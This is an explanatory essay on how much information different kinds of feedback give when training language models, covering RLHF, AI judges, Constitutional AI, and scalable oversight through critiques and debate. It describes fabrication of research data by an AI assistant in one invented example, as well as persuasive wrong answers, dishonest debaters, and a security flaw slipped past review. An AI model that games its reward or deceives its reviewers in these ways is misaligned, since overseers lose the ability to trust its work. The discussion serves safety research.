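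The 15-point gain may also be partly due to the test conditions. In another comparison, which takes its baseline from other researchers, the model already scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before training, and training the 13 numbers raised this to 91.8. Averaged over six maths tests, however, the score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the improvement from training every parameter. All the tests were in maths. Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pre-training included similar problems.

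These results fit the pass-rate formula well. Pre-training supplies the large number of bits needed to read a problem and attempt it, which raises the pass rate enough for rewards to carry information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 15.6 per cent on AIME before reinforcement learning, a pass rate at which each answer carries up to 0.62 bits. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, the 5.3 million answers from its training would have included about 53 passes and carried less than 1,000 bits altogether. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because its opponent was equally bad, so each side won about half of the earliest games.

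### Experiments on the gap

The simplest test is a guessing game. In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blogger trained small networks to memorise one number between 1 and N. Networks that saw the number needed two training examples, whatever the size of N. Those that learned only whether a guess was right needed many more:

| Possible numbers, N | Examples needed when shown the number | Guesses needed with right or wrong only |
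|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 |

The post explains the gap by comparing the 6.6 bits in a number from 1 to 100 with one bit per guess. If that were right, seven guesses would be enough. The network needed 129 because a guess with a 1 in 100 chance of success carries only 0.08 bits. The results therefore support the entropy formula better than the rule of one bit per attempt.

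The blogger also tried a reward that rose as the guess got closer. This should have carried more information, but the network needed 7,004 guesses for N = 10 and didn't succeed within 10,000 for the larger values. He thinks the network got stuck on guesses that earned partial credit, though he tried only one version of the reward. He repeated the comparison with language models, but only 3 of 120 runs learned the task, so those results aren't useful evidence.

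Giving partial credit worked better than rewarding only exact matches in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). The researchers trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Before training, it gave exactly the right answer 9.2 per cent of the time. One reward counted only exact matches, while two others also gave credit for answers that overlapped with the right one. After equal amounts of training, the average scores ranged from 27.1 to 30.7 per cent. The exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions, even though the test measured exact matches. The pass-rate formula would predict this for a weak model, but the study covers only one model and one set of training questions.

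The most practical comparison replaces the single reward with a score for every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model computes how probable it finds each token. The student's penalty for a token is:

log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is ln 10, or 2.3. If both give it 0.50, the penalty is zero. In an example about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, the student's response treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's penalties were highest on the tokens that began this wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens. A pass-or-fail reward would have lowered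 the probability of every token in the response equally.

The article quotes results from the Qwen3 developers, who applied both methods to a student model already trained on a teacher model's answers.

| Training added | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| A teacher's score for every token | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, Thinking Machines raised a student model's score on the same test from 60 to 70 per cent in about 150 training steps. It estimates that training the student to imitate more of a teacher's answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, though it had to extrapolate how much computation the imitation would need.

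Scoring every token gives a 10,000-token answer 10,000 scores instead of one, but it reduced GPU-hours only about tenfold. Many of the scores are near zero or repeat information in neighbouring scores. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Developers can't use this method to surpass their best model when no stronger model exists to serve as the teacher.

### Value, truth and human time

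How much one bit of feedback can improve a model depends on the alternatives that the model or the developer already has, so the number of bits doesn't limit the improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the example of a developer who trains eight versions of a model and keeps the one with the most correct answers. This choice adds at most three bits, since log₂ 8 is 3. But if there are only two candidates, one perfect and one poor, a single bit is enough to pick the perfect one.

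The number of bits does not distinguish true information from false. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 1 in 1,000 as the capital of Australia, a forum post that makes this mistake carries about ten bits, while a correct post carries almost none. Scores for every token can have a similar fault. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* notes that in OPSD, a related method, some large penalties may reflect only a difference in style. A check on the final answer gives less information, but with less bias.

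Human judgement has the same problem. A judge who always picks the longer answer reveals one bit per balanced pair about a preference for length, and perhaps nothing about quality. The figure of 0.19 bits in the earlier example is based on random errors, which average out over many comparisons, unlike errors that most judges share.

The formula for bits per FLOP also leaves out human time. Existing text and answer keys supply bits without new human work, but each preference judgement requires someone's attention, and a choice between two options carries at most one bit however long it takes. A contractor took three to five seconds to choose between two clips of a simulated robot, while an expert might need an hour to decide which of two research plans is better.

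## Getting more training from each human judgement

Human judgement is slow, so developers look for ways to get more training from each hour of it. Christiano proposes four in his essay on Arbital. First, developers can train an evaluator to predict people's ratings and use it to rate the question-answering system while both are still learning. Second, the evaluator could compare answers instead of scoring them, so that developers don't have to keep adjusting a scale of scores as the system improves and the standard for a good answer should rise. Third, developers can use active learning, in which people judge only the cases where their judgement is likely to be most informative. Fourth, they can use semi-supervised learning, which combines a few judged examples with many unjudged ones.

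Standard RLHF uses three of these ideas. Its reward model is an evaluator that learns from comparisons, starts from a language model trained on unjudged text, and scores answers that no person will read. It does not use active learning, since judges usually see whichever answers the policy writes. Christiano also wanted researchers to experiment with the kind of feedback. Some have recently done this by asking experts for written critiques, or by having people write principles for an AI judge to apply.

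### Choosing which answers to compare

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, added active learning to RLHF and made the updates much more frequent. They compared their algorithm with offline RLHF, which collects every comparison from the starting model, fits a reward model, and only then trains the policy. Their own algorithm repeats a short cycle for each batch of 64 prompts:

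1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict how likely the judge is to prefer one answer to another. For each prompt, the algorithm picks the pair on which these predictions vary most.
3. The judge chooses the better answer in each of the 64 pairs.
4. The algorithm updates the reward model and the small networks on these choices.
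5. The policy learns from the judged pair and from the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It then learns from another 64 prompts in the same way, without consulting the judge.

Suppose three of the small networks give answer A a probability of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 of beating answer B, and answer C a probability of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of beating answer D. The average is 0.5 for both pairs. The predictions for A and B are close together and all rate the two answers as about equally good, so the judge's choice between them would be mostly chance. The predictions for C and D are far apart, and the judge's choice would help show which of them is right. The variance is 0.0003 for the first pair and 0.107 for the second, so the algorithm picks C and D for the judge to compare.

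In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a remark about water in vegetables is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral".

To update the policy, the algorithm multiplies each answer's gradient by p − ½ + ε, where p is the predicted probability that this answer beats the other one in its pair. If p is 0.8 for one answer, its multiplier is 0.3 and the other's is −0.3, before adding ε. An ε of 0.05 would change these to 0.35 and −0.25. The researchers call ε an "affirmative nudge". Without it, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Learning more slowly or using an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results. Another term keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent parameters.

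With fewer than 20,000 choices, the algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000, a gain of more than ten times. Asghari and colleagues also project a gain of 1,000 times, with one million choices matching a billion. They got this figure by fitting the curve w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to each method's win rate against the starting model, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants, and extrapolating both curves. Their training set had only 200,000 prompts, with one choice for each, so a billion choices is 5,000 times as many as they had.

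The projection is also sensitive to the fit. When the two curves are set equal, the number of offline choices needed grows as a power of the number of online choices, and the figures above imply an exponent of about 2.2. With an exponent of 1.9, the gain at a million choices would be about 340-fold.

In this experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences made the choices in place of human judges, and it also computed the win rates. It chose at random according to its Bradley-Terry probabilities, which imitates careless human errors, but its systematic preferences counted as correct.

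It also answered immediately. At 64 choices per update, 20,000 choices take about 312 rounds. With the weekly deliveries Lambert describes, those rounds would take six years. If 64 judges worked at once and took two minutes per comparison, the judging would take just over ten hours, but developers would have to keep the judges waiting while the models updated.

### When random pairs do as well

Asghari and colleagues credit both the frequent updates and the choice of pairs, but other recent studies are less encouraging about the latter. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it with DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters, collecting new comparisons from the current policy as it trained. Their selection rule favoured prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It gave no consistent improvement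 in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The researchers think a well pre-trained model's answers are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to teach most of what there is to learn.

Selection did make the weakest model more stable. In one test of harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks when it trained on random pairs, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its average score hardly changed.

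*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for choosing pairs of answers. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote answers and a large language model acted as the judge. The researchers then used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how many benchmark points five of the methods gained over the starting model.

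| Pair chosen for each prompt | Answers judged | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One answer from a large Qwen model, one from a small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, with pairs chosen for a large gap in quality, gave a better policy than training on 60,000 random ones. However, more than half of the 12-point gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that a language model scores. The method saves judgements but not computation, since 30 models have to answer every prompt. In the last row, the researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. This worked very well for DPO but produced a poor reward model. They attribute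 the poor reward model to a lack of variety in the pairs.

Choosing the most uncertain pair, much as the DeepMind algorithm does, was worse than choosing at random for training the policy. For the reward model it was 1.9 points better, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues count as a real difference. A likely reason for the difference is that DPO trains the policy directly on the judged pair, so one answer needs to be clearly better than the other, while a reward model benefits more from corrections where its scores are uncertain. Neither study tested this explanation. The DeepMind algorithm shows the judge the uncertain pair but also trains the policy on the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

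Oh and colleagues tested a selection rule that also favoured large gaps, but it didn't help. All their answers came from a single policy, so there may have been few large gaps to find, whereas the 30 models in the other study differed greatly in size and ability.

### Learning from written critiques

An expert who has read a research plan closely knows much more about it than whether it beats another plan. Ye and Benton tried to use this knowledge by training the grader on written critiques. In both of their tasks, the model standing in for the human expert was much stronger than the policy:

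- Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI safety research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans. The roughly 360 proposals came from two real research training programmes.

For each output, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. Training directly on these scores raised the model's scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treat these gains as the most that training could achieve, and measure cheaper methods by the share of these gains they recover. A method that raises the story score by 31 points therefore recovers about 80 per cent of the gain.

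In the methods that need fewer expert judgements, a copy of the policy model acts as the grader. The policy trains on the grader's scores until the expert's scores start to fall, or for a fixed number of steps. The expert then critiques a new batch of outputs, and the researchers update the grader before training continues. They either rewrite the grader's instructions or fine-tune it, training it further to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.

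| Task | How the grader learned | Expert judgements, compared with direct training | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | not at all | only to check progress | 8% |
| Stories | better instructions | about 50 times fewer | up to 35% |
| Stories | fine-tuning, less data | up to 20 times fewer | about 80% |
| Stories | fine-tuning, more data | 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Plans | not at all | only to check progress | 39% |
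| Plans | better instructions | about 30 times fewer | about 35% |
| Plans | fine-tuning | 10 times fewer | 100% |

Better instructions helped little with the plans, which Haiku graded just as well using the expert's original instructions. They also saved fewer judgements than they might have. Each set of instructions drew on the expert's critiques of only ten outputs, but choosing between the candidates took 800 judgements for stories and 960 for plans, and each check for over-optimisation took another 100.

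Fine-tuning worked much better but needed a large first batch. Fine-tuning on only a few critiques made the story grader agree with the expert less than before. The smallest successful story runs began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update, while the largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000.

The critiques mattered more than the scores. When the grader learned only to predict the expert's scores, with as much data as in the largest runs, over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update. Each update made the grader agree with the expert again on the policy's current stories, but the agreement soon disappeared as the policy changed. In another test, a grader that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores.

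One result also supports on-policy feedback. A grader trained only on the original model's stories couldn't produce the full gain in a new policy, but graders from later rounds could, even though the new policy started from the original model.

Ye and Benton also tried choosing which outputs the expert should critique. They tried the outputs on which repeated gradings varied most, and those on which the grader and expert disagreed most. Neither rule made the grader agree with the expert more closely than random selection did. Selection did help in the DeepMind experiment, but that experiment tested something very different. In the story test, Ye and Benton chose five or ten examples from a pool of about 100 to put in the grader's instructions, and the wording of the instructions made more difference than the examples. They measured only agreement with the expert, and didn't test selection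 for fine-tuning. The DeepMind algorithm chose a pair for every prompt and changed the reward model's parameters after every 64 choices, so small improvements in the choice of pairs had thousands of chances to add up.

Like the DeepMind team, Ye and Benton used a language model in place of people, so neither study measures how much human time these methods would save. This matters especially for critiques. Having a model write a page of criticism costs only slightly more than having it give a score, whereas a person may need another half hour. If writing the critique doubled the expert's time for each plan, cutting the number of judgements tenfold would cut the hours only fivefold.

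Even a tenth of 100,000 judgements, at half an hour each, would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. The results also come from one or two runs of each method, on just two tasks.

### Constitutional AI

People can avoid judging individual outputs altogether by writing down what they want and having a language model apply it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried this for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote 16 short principles and used no human labels of harmful answers in training.

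The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask the model to explain what is wrong with its answer, and it replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. They then ask it to rewrite the answer, and it advises the user against the plan. The model critiques and rewrites its answer four times for each prompt, with a principle picked at random each time. The researchers then fine-tune a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

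The second stage resembles RLHF, except that a language model makes the comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, one of the principles and both answers, labelled A and B, and has to name the better one. The researchers use the probabilities that it gives to the two letters. If these are 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. The reward model then learns from this loss:

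loss = −0.75 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.25 log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The loss is lowest when the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the label were simply "A", the loss would keep falling as the gap widened. Using the probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

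The final reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The harmlessness comparisons would have cost about $183,000 from people at $1 each, but would cost less than $1,900 from a language model at Lambert's 2026 price of under a cent each. Developers can also change what they are training for without collecting new human labels. When early models gave preachy answers, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers, and this seemed to help.

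Crowd workers judged the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, at a similar level of helpfulness. But this wasn't a fair test of AI labels against human ones, because the AI judge's principles matched the test's instructions more closely than the human labels did. Those labels came from Anthropic's earlier project, whose instructions had probably led workers to favour evasive answers. For the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that avoided the subject.

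The policy could also over-optimise. After too much training, it added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

### How AI judges compare with people

Bai and colleagues tested language models as judges on 438 pairs of answers where the researchers had decided which was better. The language models were approaching the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when they reasoned in writing before judging. The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters, and current models are far more capable.

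*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared policies trained on human and AI labels for summarising text. The policy trained on human labels beat one that had only learned by imitation 74 per cent of the time. A policy trained on both kinds of label beat the same imitation policy 71 per cent of the time, so adding AI labels brought no benefit. The AI judge's instructions also affected the results. A policy trained on labels made with basic instructions beat one trained on labels made with detailed instructions only 41 per cent of the time.

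Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias". If each human judge is right 75 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of nine is right 95 per cent of the time. An AI judge that is right 90 per cent of the time is more accurate than any one of them, but if it always fails on the same kind of answer, asking it nine times won't correct those mistakes. Human judges also share some errors, so the difference is a matter of degree.

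AI judges make errors of their own. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a judge that compares pairs of answers. It picked the right answer 77 per cent of the time when that answer came first and 65 per cent when it came second. Developers can detect this order effect by showing each pair in both orders.

Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, and thinks larger projects will probably include human feedback eventually. Nobody has fully established which tasks AI feedback works better for than human feedback.

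### Rubrics and yes-or-no principles

A rubric breaks a judgement into separate criteria, each worth a number of points. A rubric for medical answers might give four points for a correct dose, three for naming the symptoms that require seeing a doctor, and one for plain language. A grader model then checks each answer against the criteria, and an answer that meets only the first two gets a reward of 7/8. An expert writes the rubric once, and the grader can apply it to any number of answers.

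The instructions Ye and Benton tested were rubrics of this kind, written by the stand-in expert. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. By later rounds the policy's stories were getting nearly full marks from the grader, and rewriting the rubric no longer helped. Fine-tuning worked better, perhaps because much of what the expert noticed was hard to put into a list of rules.

Wang and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, took their criteria from comments that people had already written. Their method, reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF), aims to combine the range of human judgement with the clear yes-or-no results of a maths check. They began with 40,821 prompts, each with two answers. Up to three people had written a paragraph about each answer. A language model turned these comments into principles with a yes or no attached, such as "code readability: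 no", and had to quote the words that supported each principle.

The researchers kept a principle only if everyone who had commented on the answer had raised a similar point. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000. The filter removes one-off opinions, but also points that only one careful reader noticed. A looser filter left 95,000 principles and a stricter one left 11,000, and both gave worse reward models.

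The reward model takes a prompt, an answer and a principle as input and predicts "yes" or "no". The reward is log p(yes) − log p(no), so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of ln 9, or about 2.2. The researchers compared this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same answers.

| Test of the reward model | Bradley-Terry | Yes-or-no, suitable principle for each test category | Yes-or-no, always "accuracy of information" |
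|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 78.5% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| JudgeBench | 68.9% | 76.3% | 70.9% |

The last column matters because naming a suitable principle gives the model information about what the test measures. On JudgeBench, a test of factual and logical correctness, most of the advantage disappears without that information. But developers often know what they want to reward, so being able to specify it is still useful.

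Training Qwen3-32B with this method raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 44.0 to 55.6. Training it with the Bradley-Terry model raised the score only to 47.5. However, this experiment used a version of the yes-or-no judge that reasons in writing before it answers, which takes over a hundred times as long. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't reason, so some of the difference may come from the reasoning rather than the principles.

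### The mix in recent models

Developers of open models combine these sources in several ways, according to published accounts. Melikidze and colleagues report that the developers of Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 had a pool of models write answers and a language model judge them, while those of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used pairs of answers from a larger and a smaller model, with no judge. Wang and colleagues report that recent general-purpose open models combine RLHF with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 fits this pattern, with rules for maths and code, an AI judge's preferences for helpfulness, and some examples annotated by people. These accounts don't establish what the developers of the leading closed models do.

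People still do some of the work in all of these methods. In Constitutional AI, they wrote the principles and the examples that showed the model how to apply them, compared answers for helpfulness, and made over 18,000 further comparisons to test the finished models. Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally, and say that a wider group of people should rewrite them for real use. Because there are so few principles, one badly chosen principle affects a large share of the labels. In RLBFF, more than 7,000 people wrote the original comments.

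Checking an AI judge takes far fewer human judgements than doing its work by hand. Three volunteers, working for less than an hour each, checked 126 of the principles that a language model had extracted for RLBFF against the original comments. Their majority verdict agreed with the model 88.9 per cent of the time. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about five points either way, and it would be the same if the model had produced a million labels. The volunteers agreed only moderately with one another, though, so their own disagreement may account for part of the remaining 11 per cent. People also have to repeat such checks as the policy's answers change.

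### Inherited bias and circular tests

A judge model trained on human preferences can pass the raters' biases, such as a preference for long answers, on to new models. A policy trained on that judge's rewards may then judge the next model. By then, checking the new labels for mistakes will not reveal the original raters' bias, because the labels are consistent with one another. In Constitutional AI, the feedback model that reasoned in writing had learned from human judgements of helpfulness.

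The grader may also share the policy's weaknesses and so miss its errors. Ye and Benton built each grader from the model it was grading, so any gap in the policy's knowledge of experimental design was probably a gap in the grader's too. In their experiments, the stronger expert could reveal the resulting errors. When the policy is already the best model available, only people or an independent check can reveal them.

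Tests become circular when the same judge supplies the training labels and measures the result. Oh and colleagues found an extreme case with a small, weak judge. It preferred some policies trained on its labels to the starting model in more than 90 per cent of comparisons. Those policies' accuracy on standard benchmarks had fallen by more than 10 points, which the researchers noticed only because they had also run the benchmarks.

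The DeepMind experiment also used one simulated judge for both purposes, but the judge was much larger than the policy and had learned from real preferences. The tenfold saving is good evidence that the algorithm learns a fixed judge's preferences quickly. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with human judges, at least for the final test, to find out whether people would prefer the resulting answers. For win rates near 60 per cent, about 1,000 human comparisons per policy would give a margin of error of three percentage points. At Lambert's prices, those 1,000 comparisons would cost between $1,000 and a little over $10,000.

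## Why slow judgement matters and how people can be helped to judge

Methods that need fewer judgements still need some from people, so the time each judgement takes limits what developers can train. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 judged outputs, roughly the number Ye and Benton used when they trained directly on their stand-in expert's scores. This table gives illustrative calculations, assuming a 2,000-hour working year and pay of $50 an hour.

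| Time for each judgement | Total hours | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 833 | 0.4 | $42,000 |
| 10 minutes | 16,667 | 8.3 | $833,000 |
| One working day (8 hours) | 800,000 | 400 | $40 million |

A person can read a short research report in ten minutes and might be able to repeat part of its analysis in a day. If a better training method needed only a tenth of the judgements, the day-long checks would still take 40 person-years and cost $4 million, which a large AI company could pay for an important model.

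Paying for more specialists can't remove the delay, though. Suppose the developer updates the model after every 1,000 outputs. Even with 1,000 specialists working at the same time, each update has to wait a day for their judgements, so 100 updates take 100 working days. The developer could use larger batches and fewer updates, but then more of the feedback would be about an outdated version of the model.

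### What costly judgement does to training

Developers have reason to train on tasks they can score quickly, so a model's abilities are likely to grow unevenly. DeepSeek-R1, for example, improved much more in programming competitions than on real software. Some tasks may simply be harder to learn, so the gap alone would be weaker evidence, but the developer named slow checking as a reason. The gap may not last, because companies can buy expensive judgements for the skills their customers want most.

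Developers can also replace a slow standard with a quick one that usually agrees with it. OpenAI did this when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings. Quick standards don't always fail. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned graders worked well because the expert kept correcting them as the policy changed. The danger is greatest when nobody compares the quick standard with the slow one during training, and slow judgement makes that comparison time-consuming.

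A third effect concerns qualities that matter for safety but take a long time to check, such as honesty in research. In an invented example, an AI research assistant can either run an experiment properly, which gives an impressive result 40 per cent of the time, or make up impressive data. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each paper, reward impressive results and catch made-up data 5 per cent of the time. Fabrication then earns the reward 95 per cent of the time and honest work 40 per cent, so training favours fabrication. If a day-long check caught 90 per cent of made-up data, fabrication would earn the reward only 10 per cent of the time.

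Reviewers could spend a day on each of a random tenth of the papers, rather than on every paper, and give a large penalty for fabrication. With the numbers above, honest work would score higher on average than fabricated work if the penalty were more than about five times the reward. The thorough checks would take 40 person-years instead of 400. But they would have to be very accurate, because a false accusation would bring the same penalty and could teach the model to avoid honest but surprising results.

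The best evidence for this effect is the study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on quick judgements made wrong answers more convincing. The study used reading questions and short programs, so it doesn't measure how often such training would lead to dishonest research.

### Slow to judge or impossible to judge

People could judge some work properly if they had a month, while other work might be beyond them however long they had. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that this difference is mostly one of degree. In his example, an AI agent fixes a bug and submits the change for review. A reviewer who reads everything the agent did, studies the surrounding code and runs the tests will eventually work out whether the change is good or adds a security hole. But the developer can't afford weeks of review for every change, so the budget for each one determines how subtle a fault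 the reviewer can find. If finding a fault would take more than the whole project's budget, it makes no practical difference whether finding it is impossible or only too expensive.

Shlegeris thinks much of the risk from AI comes from early systems that aren't far more intelligent than people. He finds it hard to believe that such a system could take a dangerous action that nobody would recognise as dangerous even with the whole project's budget to investigate it, but much easier to believe that the action would get past an ordinary review.

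More time helps only if the judge has something to check. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by seeing many examples. They think experts can be justifiably confident about far more questions than they could settle with a written argument that a layperson can follow. A model trained on millions of cases may likewise be right with no argument for the judge to check. A judge could sometimes wait to see whether the model's prediction comes true, but this may take years for a medical treatment or a research strategy.

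Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people give accurate feedback on work they can't readily evaluate unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes testing these methods before AI systems surpass human experts, using tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current AI systems can't. Non-specialists attempt the task with a model's help, and researchers can then use the specialists' answers to measure how much the help improved their performance.

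### Assistants and critics

In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, models help people judge other models. People first use ordinary RLHF to train assistants on small tasks that are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a source supports a sentence. These assistants then help them judge a harder task, such as reviewing the literature on a drug, so they can train a model to do it. That model can in turn help them judge something harder still. Checking a review's 200 citations at five minutes each would take a person nearly 17 hours. If assistants check them all and flag ten as doubtful, the person can examine those in 50 minutes.

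Mistakes can also accumulate. If each of three levels keeps 90 per cent of the correct judgements from the level below, and nobody corrects the rest, only 73 per cent remain. So people still need to check some of the assistants' work themselves.

A written critique is a simpler form of help. People can usually confirm a mistake that has been pointed out to them faster than they can find it themselves. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

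A critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising a bad answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether arguments between models improve the reward labels that a weaker model gives to a stronger one's answers, and found that they do so only under this condition. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an article on tests with code and logic problems, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later rebuttals hardly changed the accuracy of the labels. It recommends finding out, before each new use, whether the judge checks the criticism or just believes it. The judges in these tests were models, which may respond to criticism differently from people.

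### Debate

A critic can also invent faults in a good answer, so whoever defends the answer needs a chance to reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models through a game in which two of them take turns making short statements about a question. A person then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Because one model can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

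One short debate between strong debaters could replace a complete analysis of a question, which no person has time to read. The idea comes from Go, where a complete analysis of a position would follow every possible move. A single game follows only one path, but if both players are strong, its result is good evidence about the position. A debate likewise follows one path through all the arguments and chains of replies that a complete analysis would cover.

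The early theory showed that such debates could settle extremely complex questions with a judge of limited ability, but it assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Real models have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater might win because exposing its lie would take too much computation.

### How doubly-efficient debate limits the work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which both the honest debater and the judge have a limited amount of work to do. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest case, people always give the same answer to the same question, and the debate goes as follows:

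1. Debater A writes out every step of its work and the conclusion.
2. Debater B names one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge examines only that step, asking a person if it depends on human judgement. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it isn't.

If A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by redoing the work, but B will find no error if every step is correct. The person's task therefore stays the same size whether the work has a hundred steps or a million.

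In this version, each debater can cross-examine a separate copy of the other. The copies can't communicate, so a debater that lies has trouble keeping its answers consistent. In a version without cross-examination, A states what the situation was halfway through the work, and B chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps.

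In the table below, T is the number of steps, l is the length of a question put to a person, and K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's answers. The entries leave out constant factors.

| Cost | People always agree | People's answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Computation by an honest debater | T log T | K²T log T |
| Work by the judge | l log T | K² + l log T |
| Questions to people | a fixed number | K² |

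In principle, judging could take far less time if people examined only one disputed step per output. Suppose that a day-long check consists of 480 one-minute steps. Judging 100,000 outputs would then take 1,667 hours, which is less than one person-year, instead of 400 person-years.

But people often disagree, so the second version of the debate uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model leaves out a study because of a supposed flaw, and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that the flaw is clear. If the other debater objects, the judge asks human raters. The model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

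Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long piece of work, and K measures how much they can affect the conclusion. If changing people's answers by one percentage point can change the probability of the conclusion by at most two points, K is about 2. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. The method saves human judgements only if K is far below the square root of T. For 10,000 steps, K must be far below 100.

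The number of judgements is also much larger than the table suggests. With K at 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. The researchers chose these constants to make a proof work, and a practical version could surely use fewer samples. But the protocol requires estimating a share to within about a sixth of a percentage point here, and that alone would take hundreds of thousands of answers. Under the protocol, a correct claim wins at least 60 per cent of debates and a false one at most 40 per cent, so developers would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result. With 101 independent debates, that result would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

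The theorems also hold only if a person with enough time can check the whole written argument step by step, and if the debaters can predict people's answers very accurately, because only the judge can ask real people. In the theorems, human judgement is the standard of correctness, so if most people make the same mistake, a debater can win by agreeing with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list fallible judges and imperfect predictions among their open problems.

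A second debater may be unnecessary in some cases. A later theoretical paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), presents single-prover protocols for computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as human judgement.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the simple version of doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater can find a wrong step by repeating the work, but this isn't always possible in real arguments. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong though neither could find the mistake.

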